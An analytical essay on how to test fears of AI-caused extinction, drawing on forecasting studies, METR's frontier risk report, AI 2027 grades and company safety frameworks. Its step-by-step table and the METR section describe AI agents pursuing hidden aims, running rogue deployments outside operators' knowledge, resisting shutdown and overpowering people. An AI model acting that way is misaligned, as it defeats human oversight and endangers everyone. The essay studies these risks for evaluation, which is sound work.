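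Sienicki and Sienicki sort the evidence by how far it is from what people have observed. They treat as established that AI has improved at many measured tasks, that some systems can carry out long series of actions with tools, and that failures can spread through connected networks. They treat as open how much independence and authority future systems will have and how well safeguards will work. The most speculative part is the end of the chain, where a disaster removes the conditions for human life. They give no probability of extinction.

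Instead, they propose measuring narrower probabilities: how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often essential services survive or recover after a given disruption. If people detected 90% of dangerous episodes in time and stopped 80% of those, 28% of all episodes would continue.

Detection is timely only if a response could still work. OpenAI's alarms in July would fail this test, because the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face had stopped running a week before the alarms went off. Researchers also have to specify the system, the tasks, the observation period and what counts as success. Even then, results from a drill or a local failure may not apply to a global failure.

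Recovery rates can also mislead because a safeguard can reduce the total risk of extinction while lowering the share of catastrophes that humanity survives. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a milder AI catastrophe, which leads to extinction one time in 100, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which does so half the time. The total risk of extinction is 1.08%, and humanity survives about 89% of catastrophes. If safeguards cut the chance of the milder kind to 2%, the total risk falls to 1.02%, but humanity survives only about 75% of the remaining catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want people to judge a safeguard by its effect on the total risk, which also includes slow declines that involve no sudden catastrophe.

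### "A misaligned AI kills everyone" as a chain

The table applies the method to the best-known extinction scenario. The observations are examples of what could change a reasonable person's mind, though none would be decisive.

| Step | Would raise confidence in the scenario | Would lower it | When people can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training gives an AI lasting aims its makers did not intend | A model pursues the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, even when it expects no reward | Methods that reliably find aims planted by researchers find none in ordinary models | Now |
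| 2. The AI acts on those aims outside its operators' control | Agents in everyday use keep running or gather resources without permission | Increasingly capable agents stop when told and report problems | Now, on a small scale |
| 3. It spreads and becomes hard to remove | Agents in a closed test withstand efforts to shut them down | Staff find and remove every test agent, even as models improve | Now, in closed tests |
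| 4. People fail to stop it | Companies and governments respond too slowly in drills | Drills end in quick, coordinated shutdowns | Partly, in drills |
| 5. Most people die or lose the power to resist | AI systems control weapons and essential services without human approval | People keep working manual controls over both | Too late, though the conditions for it are visible earlier |
| 6. The survivors cannot hold out | Machines can maintain themselves and their power supply without people | Machines still need human labour, and many communities could feed themselves | Too late, though the conditions for it are visible earlier |
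| 7. The last person dies | The AI hunts small groups or takes the land they live on | The AI leaves them alone | Only too late |

RAND's warning signs, such as an AI that no longer needs people to maintain it, are mostly conditions for the late steps of an extinction scenario. They can show that extinction has become possible, but not that it would happen.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides some of the best public evidence on steps 2 and 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how they monitored the models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could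 not have made it highly robust against security measures.

On this evidence, the scenario would probably have failed at step 3 in March 2026. METR expected that barrier to weaken substantially within months, and a similar exercise it plans for late 2026 could show whether this has happened. But the exercise was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

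Passing a safety test is more reassuring the less often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden aims, and a harmless model would pass the test 99% of the time. If a model with hidden aims would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 17%, but if it would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2.5%. Researchers can estimate how often such models pass by deliberately training some with hidden aims and testing them, though aims that arise by accident may be harder to find.

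For the late steps, a range may be more honest than a single figure. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability can hide how little people know. Suppose research shows that the chance of reaching step 4 is between 2% and 5%, but the chance that the remaining steps follow can only be placed between 1% and 80%. The risk of extinction is then between 0.02% and 4%. Even if the first figure were known to be exactly 3%, the risk would still range from 0.03% to 2.4%. Better evidence about current AI would therefore leave most of this uncertainty in place, but it could still help people prevent extinction, because stopping an early step prevents the later ones.

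### AI 2027 and its grades

If a scenario has dates, people can check its early predictions before the extinction it describes would happen. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025. At first its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. They automate much of its coding in early 2026, and later that year China's government brings its AI projects together to catch up. Superhuman AI coders arrive in March 2027, and by the end of the year AI research done by AI has produced superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the race continues and AI exterminates humanity, and another in which the company slows down and people survive.

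The authors first graded themselves in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| What the scenario said about 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value that company at $500 billion in June | OpenAI had reached that value by October |
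| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months, among the top American companies |
| Its model could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons | OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their ratings of this danger |

They judged that most of the events the scenario describes were on schedule, while the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. That figure depends on how they combined the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, partly because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power.

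In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the speed at roughly 70% to 90%. This grade is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the project had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 coding scores. The project also reported clear misses. China had apparently not combined its AI projects, and the survey used to measure AI's prominence in the public mind showed no increase. The survey result was the project's biggest error, and it wondered whether it should have used a different measure. The survey may have been a poor measure, but replacing a measure after an unwelcome result makes a prediction harder to prove wrong.

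Other people also graded the scenario, and their results differed. In 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found that the best coding score was still ten percentage points short of the milestone. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the mid-2025 predictions largely correct and progress only about a month behind. The graders chose different measures from the many that a long scenario offers.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked on the scenario's timelines but expected slower progress. The strongest match it reports between the scenario and real events concerns hacking. In the scenario, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

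Another of FutureSearch's matches is much looser. In the scenario, AI safety sympathisers lose their influence or their jobs at the leading company. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision a judge later blocked. In both cases people treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but the scenario's targets are employees and the Pentagon's was a whole company. If matches this loose count, many stories would look prophetic. The update says that a story's accuracy is hard to measure, and it moves FutureSearch's forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

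Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median for superhuman coders had been 2030, three years later than in the scenario. If an event in the scenario doesn't happen on time, that therefore does not always mean their own forecasts were wrong.

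Sceptics can make dated claims too. Lunt, who thinks AI 2027 is "way off", offers rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, so readers can compare the two later.

The grades provide little evidence about extinction. Almost every claim checked so far concerns money, politics or AI's abilities, and comes before the story splits into an ending where everyone dies and one where people survive. Both endings follow the same earlier events, so predicting those events correctly cannot show which ending is more likely. The endings differ in whether people slow down and align the AI, so dated predictions about that would be more useful.

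### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks instead set thresholds, each of which pairs a dangerous ability with what the company will do if a model has it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

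This turns a vague worry about dangerous AI into a question that staff have to ask about each new model. Anthropic introduced the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These frameworks also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A company can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the test for it gives a clear result. Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons risk showed that experts can disagree about how much a model helps, and that the company may still be unsure when it has to decide. The word "sufficiently" also leaves room for judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees them.

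Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model could have dangerous abilities and never misuse them, or misbehave often but be too weak to do much damage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct in tests, so companies can also set standards for behaviour. A test of the misaligned-AI scenario would need to cover both abilities and behaviour, because the scenario requires an AI that can defeat people and behaves in ways that lead it to do so.

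A company that sets a threshold can also change it. Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, centres on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review, and includes commitments that relate to what competitors do.

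In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the new policy's basic principle is flexibility, and he thinks the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but says the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

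The change has advantages and disadvantages for anyone trying to test a fear. A risk report with outside review can contain far more evidence than a yes-or-no answer about whether an AI has crossed a threshold. But if a company has committed in advance to a specific response when its AI reaches a specific ability, outsiders can say plainly when it has broken its word. That is harder when the policy asks for an overall judgement.

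### Where the two sides part

A test does the most to settle an argument when both sides have said beforehand how the result would change their minds. To do that, they first have to know what they disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find this out in *Why They Disagree*, using nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast.

They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships, where many apparent opponents were making different claims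 that could both be true.

The models then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Speakers talked most about present facts but disagreed mainly about causes and the future. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep modifying itself until nobody can guarantee its safety, and thinks humanity would get no second chance. Because they disagree about these predictions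 rather than the value of human life, testing whether AI progresses gradually and whether defensive AI works would bear directly on their dispute.

The 9,182 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 193 conclusions. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models judged the contradictions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments against what the speakers had said and had no reservations about 196, but this did not test the judgements about contradictions. Many of the conclusions are about control rather than extinction. The results are therefore better evidence of how people argue in public than of exactly how often experts disagree.

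Some of the disagreement could come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about the subject were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between worried participants and sceptics is a better test of whether people who understand each other's arguments come to agree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate hardly moved from 0.10%, and the worried group's fell only from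 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public and political attention to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result from the Institute's 2022 tournament, in which neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

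The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by about 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a good crux might matter. A worried person who starts at 25% would drop to 6.2% if the answer were yes and rise to 29.7% if it were no. This person doesn't know which way the estimate will move but gives yes a 20% chance, so the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is still 25%.

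One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could, for example, copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. METR's findings from early 2026 are a partial answer.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so a result that persuaded one could leave the other unconvinced. Sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy, although people often discuss it.

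Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. But their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

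The assumption about speed can now be partly tested. By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions from the earlier tournament had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Nine of the 11 sceptics in the later collaboration were superforecasters.

Faster progress would raise many experts' estimates of the danger. In a survey from May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was, by 2100, to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work. People will know by 2030 which description is closer, so disagreement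 about the speed of progress should shrink. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one this large, and that disagreement could take much longer to settle.

People who disagree about the odds may still agree on what to do. Several of the collaboration's sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.
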